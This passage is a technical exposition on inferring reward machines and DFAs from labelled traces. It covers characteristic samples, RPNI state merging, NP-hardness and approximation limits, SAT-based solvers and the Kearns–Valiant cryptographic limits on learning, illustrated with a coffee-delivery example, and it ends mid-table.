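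At step t, their method discards any of the first t candidates that contradict an example. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every remaining candidate earlier on the list contains it. The critical candidates form a chain in which each language contains the next. The true language eventually joins the chain for good, because the examples rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain it. From then on, the last language in the chain is either the true one or a subset of it, so any unseen string from it belongs to the true language. The learner never learns which language in the chain is the true one.

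If the candidates are the office task and the coffee task, a generator can produce coffee deliveries from the start and be right either way. That is enough for an agent that only has to keep succeeding, but the agent will never learn whether it could have skipped the coffee. In general, the outputs may come from a smaller and smaller part of the true language.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask how many examples a generator needs before its output is guaranteed to be correct. For a family of f regular languages over two events, each with an automaton of at most s states, 2 to the power sᶠ distinct examples are enough. With three-state automata, that is 512 examples for a family of two languages and about 134 million for a family of three. They also construct families that need nearly as many. The difficulty arises when several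 candidates share a large but finite set of strings. If a generator has seen exactly these strings, no new string belongs to every candidate.

These results assume that the examples come from the teacher. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results on generation, also covers a setting in which the generator's own earlier outputs can reappear among the examples, just as an agent's own attempts can end up in its training record. The generator must always propose a language from the family, and its proposals must eventually all be subsets of the true language. For some families of only three languages, no deterministic generator can do this.

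## Samples that settle the answer, and state merging

A learner that sees every possible trace with its label can identify any regular task in the limit, but there is no bound on how many traces it needs to do so. In 1978 Gold proposed a stricter standard, under which a small, fixed set of labelled traces must be enough for a fast algorithm to find the right automaton. DFAs meet this standard, and the best-known algorithm that achieves it merges states of the prefix tree.

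### Characteristic samples

A characteristic sample is defined for a particular task and algorithm. Given the sample, with or without further correctly labelled traces, the algorithm returns an automaton for the task. Without the condition on further traces, a teacher could cheat by encoding the automaton's transition table in c's and o's for the learner to decode.

De la Higuera (1997), in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, builds on Gold's proposal. An algorithm identifies a class of languages with polynomial time and data if it meets two conditions:

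- For any sample, it returns a consistent automaton in time polynomial in the size of the sample, which is the total length of its traces.
- Every language in the class has a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton for that language.

Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021), in *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, describe how to build such a sample from a minimal DFA. They choose, for each state, a trace that reaches it and, for each pair of states, a continuation that distinguishes them. The sample consists of the chosen traces and all their one-event extensions, each followed by every continuation and labelled. The extensions show where the transitions lead. In the coffee task, the traces ε, c and co reach the three states, and the continuations ε and o distinguish them. This gives eleven labelled traces, the longest with four events.

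For a seven-state task over two events, the recipe needs at most 7 × 3 × 21 = 441 traces, while the minimum for singling out a language of that size is 35 labels.

### Why the algorithm matters

A characteristic sample can fit several tasks. Suppose ε and c are positive and o, oc and oo are negative. These labels fit a task that rewards any number of coffees as long as the agent stays out of the office, and also a task that adds a limit of one coffee. Fisman and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that the sample can be characteristic for the task without the limit. The algorithm has to return the task with the limit only on other samples, such as those in which cc is negative.

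The algorithm cannot assign samples to tasks arbitrarily, however. If two different tasks had characteristic samples that each fit both tasks, the algorithm would have to return both tasks when given the combined sample, which is impossible. So at least one of the samples must contain a trace on which the tasks differ.

A small sample can always settle the answer for DFAs, because two small DFAs with different languages always disagree on some short trace. This is not always possible for nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states for the same event and accept a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. They recognise the same languages as DFAs, sometimes with far fewer states. For example, if the task is to have collected a coffee exactly ten events before the end, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a DFA needs 1,024.

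De la Higuera proves that no algorithm identifies nondeterministic automata with polynomial time and data. For example, suppose one task rewards every trace, and another rewards every trace except those in which the number of coffees is a positive multiple of all nine primes from 2 to 23. A nondeterministic automaton with 101 states can represent the second task. It guesses one of the primes at the first coffee, counts coffees in a cycle of that length, and accepts if the count is not a multiple of that prime. The shortest trace on which the two tasks differ has 223,092,870 coffees, so one of the two characteristic samples would have to contain a trace at least that long. Including another prime p adds only p states but makes the shortest such trace p times longer, so no polynomial in the number of states can bound the sample size.

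### How RPNI merges states

José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (short for "regular positive and negative inference") in 1992. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Build the prefix tree, and mark each state as accepting, rejecting or unlabelled.
2. Keep the start state. Take the other states in order of the length of the trace that reaches them, with ties in alphabetical order.
3. Try to merge each state with the kept states, starting with the oldest.
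4. After each merge, fold the machine. If a state now has two transitions for the same event, merge the states they lead to, and repeat until no such pair is left.
5. If a positive and a negative trace now end in the same state, undo the merge and try the next kept state. Otherwise, accept the merge and move on.
6. If every merge fails, keep the state as a new state of the automaton.

Oncina and García's version builds the tree from the positive traces alone and undoes a merge if the machine then accepts a negative trace. Later "evidence-driven" versions choose the merge with the most support from the labels instead of following a fixed order.

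In one sample from the coffee task, co, cco, coc, coo and oco are positive and ε, c, o, cc and oo are negative. Its prefix tree has eleven states, including one for oc, which has no label.

| State | Merge tried | Effect of folding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | with start | co joins o | fails, because co is positive and o is negative |
| o | with start | oo joins start, oc joins c, oco joins co | succeeds |
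| cc | with start | cco joins start | fails, because cco is positive and ε is negative |
| cc | with c | cco joins co | succeeds |
| co | with start, then with c | none needed to see the conflict | both fail, so co becomes a new state |
| coc | with start, with c, then with co | none needed | succeeds with co |
| coo | with start, with c, then with co | none needed | succeeds with co |

The result is the true task's three-state machine. RPNI found it after attempting twelve merges, although there are 678,570 ways to partition the tree's eleven states.

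The traces co and o together stopped RPNI from merging c with the start state, and cco stopped it from merging cc with the start state. The labels of ε and c stopped it from merging rewarded states with the others. RPNI would have given the same answer without oo, cc and oco. The remaining seven traces are therefore a characteristic sample for RPNI, because adding correctly labeled traces can never block a correct merge or remove a conflict that blocks a wrong one. Four different three-state DFAs fit those seven traces, and RPNI returns the right one because of the order in which it tries merges.

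If only oo is missing from the original ten traces, RPNI still returns the coffee task. But a version that tried the newest kept state first would merge o with c, since no remaining trace rules out the merge. It would return the objective in which an early office visit counts as getting coffee.

If only cco is missing, RPNI itself learns the wrong machine. The state for cc then has no continuation that could distinguish it from the start state, so the merge succeeds. In the resulting machine, a second coffee cancels the first, so cco is not rewarded. The version that builds its tree from positive traces would not reward cco either, because it would have no transition for a second coffee.

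### Samples with no gaps

RPNI can make mistakes where the sample has gaps. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin studied samples that contain every string up to some length, which Parekh and Honavar call complete labelled samples. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm finds a smallest consistent DFA for such a sample in polynomial time, according to *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1989).

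The algorithm goes through the prefix tree from the root, comparing each state with the states kept so far. If the new state agrees with a kept state on every continuation that the sample labels for both, the algorithm merges them. If it matches no kept state, the algorithm keeps it. The kept state in each comparison is at least as close to the root, so the sample labels every continuation that must be checked. Merging replaces the beginning of a trace with one that is no longer than the original and leads to the same label, so the final machine is consistent with the sample. It is also as small as possible, because each pair of kept states is distinguished by some continuation in the sample, and any consistent DFA must keep them apart.

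The smallest DFA may still be the wrong one if the traces are too short. In the coffee task, 18 three-state DFAs fit the labels of all seven traces of at most two events. A sample of all traces of up to 2n − 2 events is enough for a task with at most n states. For ten states, that sample has 524,287 traces, whereas the recipe for characteristic samples needs at most 1,350. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample, but a sample of all traces up to a given length grows exponentially with that length.

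Pitt and Warmuth report a result by Angluin that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the strings is missing. This result concerns the worst case. Lang (1992), in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, found experimentally that sparse data are often enough for an approximately correct answer when both the machine and the sample are random.

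### State merging for reward machines

In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) adapt RPNI to learn reward machines in environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and actions have predictable results. Each state of their prefix tree stores the rewards that followed particular observations and actions. Two states can merge if their rewards agree for every observation and action recorded at both.

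Their guarantee requires the traces to visit every state of the true machine, use every transition, and contain conflicting evidence for any two recorded histories that lead to different states. The last condition is stronger than necessary. In the ten-trace coffee sample, no recorded trace continues after oo, so nothing distinguishes oo from c, but RPNI still finds the right machine.

Wu and colleagues infer a second automaton alongside the reward machine, called a transition machine, that predicts what the agent will see next. Its state can record, for example, whether the agent has the key to a locked room. In a 25-by-25 grid, their method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, from either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. Without the transition machine's state as an extra input, the reward machine had 218 states with 1,000 traces and 15 with 10,000. An agent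 that used both machines learned the optimal policy.

State merging was also much faster than methods that turn inference into a general optimisation problem. In a four-by-four grid it took 3.9 seconds, compared with about 5,500 for integer programming and more than 6,000 for a method based on hidden Markov models. When Wu and colleagues left uneventful steps in the traces on the larger grid instead of removing them, inference from 10,000 traces took almost 16 times as long, and inference from 1,000 traces did not finish within 48 hours.

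### When an event is a set of facts

The coffee task has two events, but a reward machine usually reads the set of propositions true at a step, such as "at the coffee machine" or "on a decoration". With k propositions there are 2ᵏ possible sets, and an ordinary DFA treats each as a separate letter. Twenty propositions give 1,048,576 letters, so a three-state machine has more than three million transitions, and a characteristic sample for RPNI would have to cover all of them.

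A symbolic automaton labels each transition with a condition, such as "coffee and no decoration", instead of a single letter. One transition can then stand for hundreds of thousands of letters, but the learner must infer the conditions as well as the states. Fisman and colleagues show that the type of condition determines whether this is feasible.

Suppose each coffee event records the coffee's age in minutes, and the task accepts only coffee below a certain age. If a fresh coffee was accepted and a coffee 100 minutes old was rejected, the cutoff could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Fisman and colleagues prove that symbolic automata with interval conditions like this have polynomial-size characteristic samples, which a program can compute in polynomial time. Their samples include the lowest value of each interval, so if the cutoff is 30 minutes, the sample includes a coffee exactly 30 minutes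 old.

Their algorithm discards any trace with values it considers unnecessary, infers an ordinary DFA from the rest, and then extends each value to an interval. If the result contradicts the original sample, the algorithm returns the prefix tree, which does not generalise to longer traces. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, avoid this problem by starting with a single interval that covers every value. Their algorithm, SAI, merges states much as RPNI does, and splits an interval only when it can neither merge the state that the interval leads to nor keep that state as a new one. For an automaton with 10 states and 20 transitions, SAI's characteristic sample has at most 280 traces, while the earlier algorithm's can have 18,100.

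Some automata have conditions that combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Fisman and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can learn these automata efficiently from characteristic samples that a program can compute in polynomial time. Suppose one task rewards a trace only if it has a single step whose propositions satisfy a given formula, and another task never gives a reward. If any combination of propositions satisfies the formula, the two tasks differ, and one of their characteristic samples must contain such a combination. A program that could compute both samples in polynomial time could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem, by checking every combination in them.

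Letting the learner ask questions does not remove the difficulty. If a reward depends on one exact combination of 20 propositions, the learner may need 1,048,575 questions to find it, even if it can ask both about individual traces and whether its current guess is right.

The proof for propositional conditions concerns computing the samples, which can be hard even when the samples are tiny. Fisman and colleagues construct a class of regular languages in which each language has a characteristic sample of at most two strings, but no program can produce these samples for every language in the class. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops.

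### Recognising a characteristic sample

Someone who knows the task can build a characteristic sample for it, but a learner that has only traces cannot tell whether its sample is characteristic. The ten coffee traces are characteristic for the coffee task, but they also fit a task in which a third coffee before delivery permanently cancels the order. RPNI returns the same three-state machine whichever task produced the traces, and that machine is wrong if the true task has the extra rule.

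Fisman and colleagues point out that an algorithm can fail on arbitrarily large samples, so more traces do not necessarily help. For example, a million traces might include agents who picked up a second coffee before delivering the first, but if all of those traces ended at the second pickup, RPNI would still conclude that the second coffee cancels the first, as it did when cco was missing.

If the task's automaton were known to have at most three states, the ten traces would identify the coffee task, because no other language with an automaton that small fits them all. But the traces alone cannot establish that limit.

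## Why finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard

State merging is fast, but it finds the smallest automaton reliably only when the sample is rich enough. On an arbitrary sample, one bad early merge can produce an automaton much larger than necessary. Finding a smallest DFA consistent with any given sample, known as the minimum consistent DFA problem, is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is even roughly as small.

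### The decision problem

Complexity theorists usually study a yes-or-no version of the problem, which is to decide, given a sample and a number m, whether there is a consistent DFA with at most m states. An algorithm for this version can also find the smallest size if we run it with m = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes.

An algorithm counts as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. The DFA problem is in NP because a fast algorithm can check a proposed DFA by running the sample's traces through it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most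 computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm that is right on every input.

Gold and Angluin both published proofs in 1978 that the DFA problem is NP-hard, but *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that both proofs concern Mealy machines, which attach the label to the last transition instead of the last state. Mealy machines can be smaller than DFAs. If a task rewards every trace that ends with an office visit, a Mealy machine needs one state and a DFA needs two.

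The difference matters for proofs about tasks with only two events, where later writers had adapted Gold's argument to DFAs. Lingg and colleagues found counterexamples to two of these adaptations, one in a 2010 textbook by de la Higuera and one in a 2015 article by Henning Fernau, Pinar Heggernes and Yngve Villanger. The article's method turns a logical formula into a sample that a DFA of a given size should fit only if the formula is satisfiable. But for one unsatisfiable formula with four variables and six clauses, the sample fits a 12-state DFA that the method was supposed to rule out. The theorem is still true, and Lingg and colleagues gave a correct proof.

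### From colouring a graph to fitting a sample

Histories that the sample distinguishes cannot share a state, so assigning histories to states is similar to colouring a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and a colouring must give joined vertices different colours. Deciding whether K colours are enough is NP-complete, even for K = 3.

In 2020 Chenyi Zhang turned this similarity into a proof, which Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) restate in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*. The proof uses one event for each vertex and one for each edge. In the office example, event v₁ could mean taking a coffee from machine 1, and event e₁₂ could mean delivering it to an office that pays for coffee from machine 1 but not from machine 2. The sample below is for a triangle, a graph of three vertices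 that are all joined to each other.

| Label | Traces |
|---|---|
| Positive | ε, v₁e₁₂, v₁e₁₃, v₂e₂₃ |
| Negative | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₂e₁₂, v₃e₁₃, v₃e₂₃ |

The continuation e₁₂ distinguishes v₁ from v₂, because v₁e₁₂ is positive and v₂e₁₂ is negative. Likewise, e₁₃ distinguishes v₁ from v₃, and e₂₃ distinguishes v₂ from v₃. So v₁, v₂ and v₃ lead to three different states. All three must reject, while the start state must accept because ε is positive, so the automaton needs at least four states.

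Four states are also enough. Let each vᵢ lead from the start state to a state i. From state 1, both e₁₂ and e₁₃ lead back to the start state, which accepts. From state 2, e₂₃ leads to the start state and e₁₂ leads back to state 2. From state 3, e₁₃ and e₂₃ both lead back to state 3. The remaining transitions can go anywhere, because the sample never uses them.

Removing the edge between vertices 1 and 3, along with the two traces that contain e₁₃, leaves nothing to distinguish v₁ from v₃. They can then share a state, so three states are enough. The smaller graph needs only two colours because vertices 1 and 3 can have the same one.

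The same argument works for any graph. If K colours are enough, a DFA can use one rejecting state per colour plus the start state. Conversely, a consistent DFA with K + 1 states has at most K rejecting states, since it must accept something. Colouring each vertex by the state its event leads to gives joined vertices different colours, because the event for their edge distinguishes those states. So K colours are enough exactly when K + 1 states are. A graph with V vertices and E edges gives only 1 + V + 2E traces, none longer than two events, so the translation is fast. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest DFA would therefore give a fast algorithm for colouring graphs.

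The proof does not need the positive label on ε, which is odd for a task because it rewards doing nothing. If ε is negative, the start state can also serve as one of the colour states, and a separate accepting state keeps the total at K + 1. In this version no trace continues after a reward, so the problem is NP-hard even if every episode ends at the first reward.

### Two events are enough

Zhang's proof uses more events as the graph grows, whereas the coffee task has only two. Dumitru and colleagues keep the number of events fixed by writing each vertex and edge as a short code, which here can consist of c's and o's. A DFA needs extra states to read the codes, and these could obscure the number of colours. They therefore insert a run of L coffees between the vertex's code and the edge's code, with a positive label after the last coffee and negative labels before it.

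A DFA cannot process this run with a loop, because it has to count to L, so each colour needs its own chain of about L states. If L is greater than the number of states needed to read all the codes, K colours are enough exactly when some consistent DFA has fewer than (K + 1)L states. For the triangle, L = 25 works. The sample then has six traces of 29 events each, with a label after every event, and the smallest consistent DFA has between 75 and 99 states.

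Lingg and colleagues use a different reduction to prove hardness with two events. They start from formulas in which each clause contains only plain variables or only negated ones. If the number of clauses plus the number of variables is k, their sample rewards a run of k coffees but no shorter run except the empty one. In a consistent DFA with k states, the coffee transitions must then form a single loop through all the states, and each state stands for one clause or one variable. The other traces force an office visit in a clause's state to lead to the state of a variable in that clause. A second office visit reaches the accepting state if that variable is true. Filling in the office transitions therefore amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

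### A reward signal at every step

Recording the reward after every event, as in the coffee sample, labels every prefix of every trace, but this does not make the problem easy in general. The samples used by Zhang and by Dumitru and colleagues already label every prefix. Dumitru and colleagues also prove hardness for Mealy machines, and a reward machine that gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each transition is a Mealy machine.

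The problem remains NP-complete even if the sample is a single run with two kinds of event and a label after each event. This is the situation of an agent that acts in one long episode and never restarts. Ueno and colleagues had earlier covered a single run with labels after only some of the events.

The proof joins the short traces from the two-event construction into one long string. Without restarts, the DFA could begin each piece in a different state, and the comparison between pieces would fail. So the string has a run of N coffees before each piece, all positive except the last, where N is larger than (K + 1)L. The run forces the DFA into the same state each time, because a DFA that ended one of these runs in a different state would need a second chain of N states and would exceed the limit of N + (K + 1)L. For the triangle, with L = 25 and N = 101, the whole sample is one string of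 780 events, and the smallest consistent DFA has between 177 and 201 states.

### Why a nearly smallest automaton is also hard to find

A learner might settle for an automaton somewhat larger than the smallest one. An approximation algorithm guarantees an answer within a stated factor of the smallest size. For the DFA problem, Li and Vazirani showed in 1987 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of 9/8 unless P = NP.

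Pitt and Warmuth proved the stronger result that, if P ≠ NP, then for any constant k, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states, where opt is the smallest possible number. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee a DFA with fewer states than the square of the optimum, even though that bound would allow up to 99 states where 10 are enough. The result holds even with two events, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression instead of a DFA. Dumitru and colleagues extend the result for DFAs to samples that label every prefix.

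Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, express the gap in terms of n, the total number of events in all the sample's traces. For any small constant ε > 0 (here a number, not the empty trace), it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that have a consistent DFA with n^ε states from samples for which every consistent DFA has at least n^(1−ε) states. With a million events and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 states versus about 250,000. These figures only illustrate the scale, since the theorem concerns what happens as n grows.

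An algorithm that memorises the traces by returning their prefix tree is already within a factor of about n of the optimum, because the tree has at most n + 1 states. No fast algorithm can guarantee even the slightly better factor of n^(1−ε).

Their proof again starts from colouring, where it is NP-hard to tell graphs that need very few colours from graphs that need almost as many colours as they have vertices. Translating a graph directly into a two-event sample does not preserve this gap, because the codes can add a number of states proportional to the square of the number of vertices, while the number of colours never exceeds the number of vertices. Chalermsook and colleagues therefore enlarge the graph before translating it. They replace every vertex with a copy of the whole graph, and if two original vertices were joined, they join every vertex in one copy to every vertex in the other.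 For the triangle, this gives nine vertices that are all joined to one another, so it needs nine colours instead of three. When the graph is multiplied k times in this way, the number of colours grows roughly as a k-th power, while the overhead for the codes stays at the fourth power of the original number of vertices, so it no longer matters for large k.

Combined with earlier work by Board and Pitt, the theorem also limits learning from random traces. Unless NP = RP (RP is a version of P for algorithms that may use random choices), no fast learner that must output a DFA can approximately learn every DFA from random labelled traces. For learners that may output other kinds of predictors, the known limits rest on stronger assumptions, such as those used in cryptography.

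Nobody knows how well a fast algorithm can approximate the smallest DFA for a single run with all its prefixes. The hardness proof needs long stretches of coffees, which make up most of the automaton. Giving every vertex its own colour therefore produces a DFA less than twice as large as the smallest, so the construction cannot rule out a fast algorithm that gets within a factor of two. Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether a better construction exists or whether the single-run case has a good approximation algorithm.

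Given these results, no later algorithm can find the smallest consistent automaton in polynomial time unless P = NP. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) still describes the k-state question as NP-hard. It also describes an earlier system that used RPNI to find small automata because using a solver to find minimal ones did not scale.

### Samples and sizes that make the problem easier

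Lang's experiments suggest that random samples can be much easier than the worst case, and some conditions on the sample remove the difficulty altogether. One such condition is the completeness that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm relies on. In 2016, Vázquez de Parga, García and López showed that the algorithm still finds a smallest DFA under a weaker condition. Zhang found an even weaker one for samples that label every prefix.

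The problem is also easier when there are few states, provided that there are few events too. Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger (2013), in *A Multivariate Analysis of Some DFA Problems*, consider an algorithm that tries every transition table with t states. For each table, it marks the states where positive traces end as accepting and checks that no negative trace ends in one of them. With s events there are t^(ts) tables, or 10²⁰ for ten states and two events. Fernau and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general.

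When the number of possible events is unlimited, the problem is NP-complete even for two states, a result that Angluin had found earlier but never published. This matters for reward machines because five propositions already give 32 possible events. If all of them occur in the sample, a three-state machine has 3⁹⁶ possible tables, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Restricting traces to two events still leaves the problem NP-complete for three states. Fernau and colleagues solve the case of two states and two traces, but leave open whether a small number of traces makes the problem easy.

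### Exact solvers

Exact tools solve the decision problem with a SAT solver. They check whether a consistent DFA exists with one state, then two, then three, and stop at the first size for which one does. Since the solver has ruled out every smaller size, that DFA is the smallest possible.

The translation uses true-or-false variables to represent which DFA state each state of the prefix tree maps to, where each transition leads, and which DFA states accept. Conditions on these variables require that each DFA state has exactly one transition per event, that the tree's transitions agree with the DFA's, and that the accepting states agree with the sample's labels. For the coffee sample, whose tree has four states, the problem has 7 variables with one DFA state, 18 with two and 33 with three. Only the three-state problem has a solution.

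The solver can be slow to reach a "no" answer because it may have to rule out the same DFA many times with its states numbered differently. With the start state fixed, the other states of a ten-state DFA can be numbered in 9! = 362,880 ways. Ulyantsev and colleagues add conditions that number the states in the order a search from the start state reaches them, which leaves one numbering for each DFA.

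*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) shrinks the prefix tree before calling the solver. It merges two tree states only if the sample gives exactly the same labels to all their continuations, so it loses no information and makes no guess about missing labels. On one highly regular set of strings of length 10 over six symbols, merging reduced more than 20 million states to 2,533.

The comparison between DFAMiner and DFA-Inductor, an earlier SAT-based program from Ulyantsev's group, used random samples over two symbols, with 100 samples for each size of DFA and 50 strings per state. Each run had a limit of 1,200 seconds. The figures for DFAMiner are for a variant that compresses the positive and negative strings separately.

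| States in the DFA that produced the sample | DFA-Inductor, mean seconds | DFA-Inductor, solved | DFAMiner, mean seconds | DFAMiner, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| 8 | 3.6 | 100% | 1.3 | 100% |
| 10 | 51 | 100% | 18 | 100% |
| 12 | 400 | 96% | 144 | 100% |
| 14 | 1,126 | 19% | 810 | 76% |
| 16 | 1,188 | 1% | 1,168 | 4% |

DFAMiner was about three times as fast on most sizes, but this speedup let it handle only one or two more states. Between 9 and 13 states, each additional state multiplied its running time by 2.6 to 4.7. The means in the last two rows understate the difficulty, because the time limit cut off many of the runs. Most hand-written reward machines in the literature are well within this range, although a real sample may have many more than two events.

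### Several small automata instead of one

Some tasks have a large DFA only because they combine several small requirements. If an agent has to collect ten items in any order, a single DFA needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which items it has. Ten separate DFAs, one per item, need only two states each, and the agent succeeds when all ten accept.

In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) search for such groups with a SAT solver. Every DFA in the group must accept each positive trace, and at least one must reject each negative trace. Their tool also compresses the prefix tree, but it must keep the negative traces apart, because if two of them shared a tree state, the solver could satisfy the condition by rejecting one and accepting the other.

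They tested it on samples from tasks made of ordered subtasks, with a limit of ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory. With four events and groups of six DFAs, the new tool solved 1,089 of 1,090 samples. An earlier tool that used the full prefix tree solved 72 and nearly always ran out of memory on the rest. A variant of the new tool minimises the total number of states without fixing the number of DFAs. For each total, it tries every way to divide the states among DFAs. Ten states can be divided in 12 ways, such as 5 + 5 or 2 + 2 + 3 + 3. The variant solved every sample with two or four events in under a second, but only 689 of 1,190 with eight events.

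The hardness results still apply when a task is decomposed into a group of DFAs, since a single DFA is a group of one. Decomposition also changes which answer counts as the smallest. Suppose a sample fits both a seven-state DFA and a group of three two-state DFAs that together describe a task needing eight states in a single DFA. A learner that minimises the states of one DFA selects the seven-state DFA, while one that minimises the total over a group selects the group, which has six states in total. The two learners then give the agent different objectives from the same traces.

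## Cryptographic limits on learning automata

An agent that only has to predict which traces earn reward does not need the smallest automaton, or any automaton. A large neural network would do, even if it were wrong about a few rare traces. The NP-hardness of finding a smallest consistent DFA does not rule out a fast way to train such a predictor. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (presented in 1989, published in full in 1994) shows that no such method exists for DFAs in general, assuming that some well-known ciphers are secure.

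### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant introduced the probably approximately correct (PAC) model of learning in 1984. The learner receives a sample of traces, drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution and labelled by the true task. It knows neither the distribution nor the task. It outputs a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new trace from the same distribution. A PAC learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every task and distribution. An efficient PAC learner also runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length of the traces and the size of the task's automaton.

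A proper learner must output a hypothesis of the same kind as the task, here a DFA. An improper learner may output any program that labels traces quickly, and this freedom can make a hard problem easy. Kearns and Valiant mention rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", which are NP-hard to learn if the hypothesis must have the same form. But this rule is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". A learner that may output a list of such "or" conditions can start with every possible condition and cross out each one that a positive example violates.

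The limit that Chalermsook and colleagues proved for DFAs applies only to proper learners.

### How many traces are enough

Suppose a learner considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and outputs any that fits the sample. A hypothesis with an error above ε fits one random trace with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent traces with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such bad hypothesis fits the whole sample is therefore below |H| e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

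m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A three-state DFA over two events has 5,832 possible tables, so 234 traces are enough for an error of 5% with 95% confidence, since 20 × (8.67 + 3.00) ≈ 233.3. Counting the 1,054 distinct languages instead of the tables lowers this to 200.

| States, at most | Possible tables | Traces that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 234 |
| 10 | about 10²³ | 1,120 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³⁰ | 19,867 |

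The number of traces needed grows only slightly faster than the number of states. The guarantee covers only traces drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so a DFA that is wrong about every trace beginning with oo can still meet it if fewer than one trace in twenty begins that way. A program that tries DFAs one after another until one fits the sample is a PAC learner in this sense and needs little data, but it is too slow, since with 100 states it may have to try 10⁴³⁰ transition tables.

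### Training a learner to break a cipher

Kearns and Valiant treat an eavesdropper on a public-key cipher as a learner. In such a cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The eavesdropper can therefore produce as many examples as she likes of encrypted messages paired with the originals. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, the cipher would be insecure.

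RSA, one of the ciphers they use, works with remainders after division by N, the product of two secret primes. The public key is N and an exponent e. A message x encrypts to xᵉ mod N, and raising this to a secret exponent d mod N gives x back. With the toy key N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 5 becomes 125 mod 33 = 26.

Each training example contains an encrypted message r together with its repeated squares r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, all mod N. The label is positive if the original message was odd. For N = 33 and r = 26, the list begins 26, 16, 25, 31. Someone who knows that d = 7 = 1 + 2 + 4 can decrypt by multiplying the first three numbers. The product is 26 × 16 × 25 = 10,400, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so the label is positive. The squares give the eavesdropper no new information, since she could compute them herself, but they make decryption simple enough for a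 Boolean formula of polynomial size.

A DFA can evaluate such a formula if the trace repeats the input. Take the formula "(x₁ and x₃) or x₂", with the three bits arriving in order, written as c for 1 and o for 0. If x₁ is 0, the bracket is false and the DFA moves on to x₂. If x₁ is 1, it skips to x₃. If x₃ is then 0, the result depends on x₂. The DFA cannot go back to x₂, but it can read it in a second copy of the input.

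In general, the DFA works through the variables in the order they appear in the formula and skips those that no longer matter. It only has to remember which variable it needs next and its position in the current copy of the input. For a formula with s variable occurrences and n input bits, s × n + 2 states and s copies are enough. Pitt and Warmuth had already shown that a fast learner for DFAs would yield a fast learner for Boolean formulas.

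Given such a learner, an eavesdropper who knows only N and e could read RSA messages as follows:

1. Choose random messages, encrypt them, add the repeated squares, copy the result as often as the DFA requires, and label each trace by whether its message is odd.
2. Run the learner on these traces. Some DFA of polynomial size, with d built into its transitions, labels them all correctly, so the learner's guarantee applies.
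3. Use the learner's hypothesis to predict whether the message behind an intercepted ciphertext is odd.
4. Multiply the ciphertext by 2ᵉ, which turns it into an encryption of 2x mod N, and predict again. If x is below N/2, then 2x is even. If x is above N/2, the remainder is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. The prediction therefore reveals which half of the range contains x.
5. Keep doubling. Each prediction halves the range.

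For the message 5, the doubled values are 10, 20, 7, 14 and 28. Their parities are even, even, odd, even and even, and only the message 5 produces this sequence.

Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that predicting the last bit slightly better than chance is enough to recover the whole message. Kearns and Valiant therefore rule out even weak learners, whose accuracy only has to exceed one half by a small margin. The form of the hypothesis does not matter, because the eavesdropper only runs it.

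They repeat the argument for two other problems, involving quadratic residues and Blum integers. A quadratic residue is a number that is a square mod N. A Blum integer is a product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 33 = 3 × 11.

| Assumed to be hard | Number in each example | Label | What a learner would make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting RSA | an encrypted message | whether the message is odd | reading messages |
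| Recognising quadratic residues | a number that passes an easy first test | whether it is a square mod N | telling squares from non-squares |
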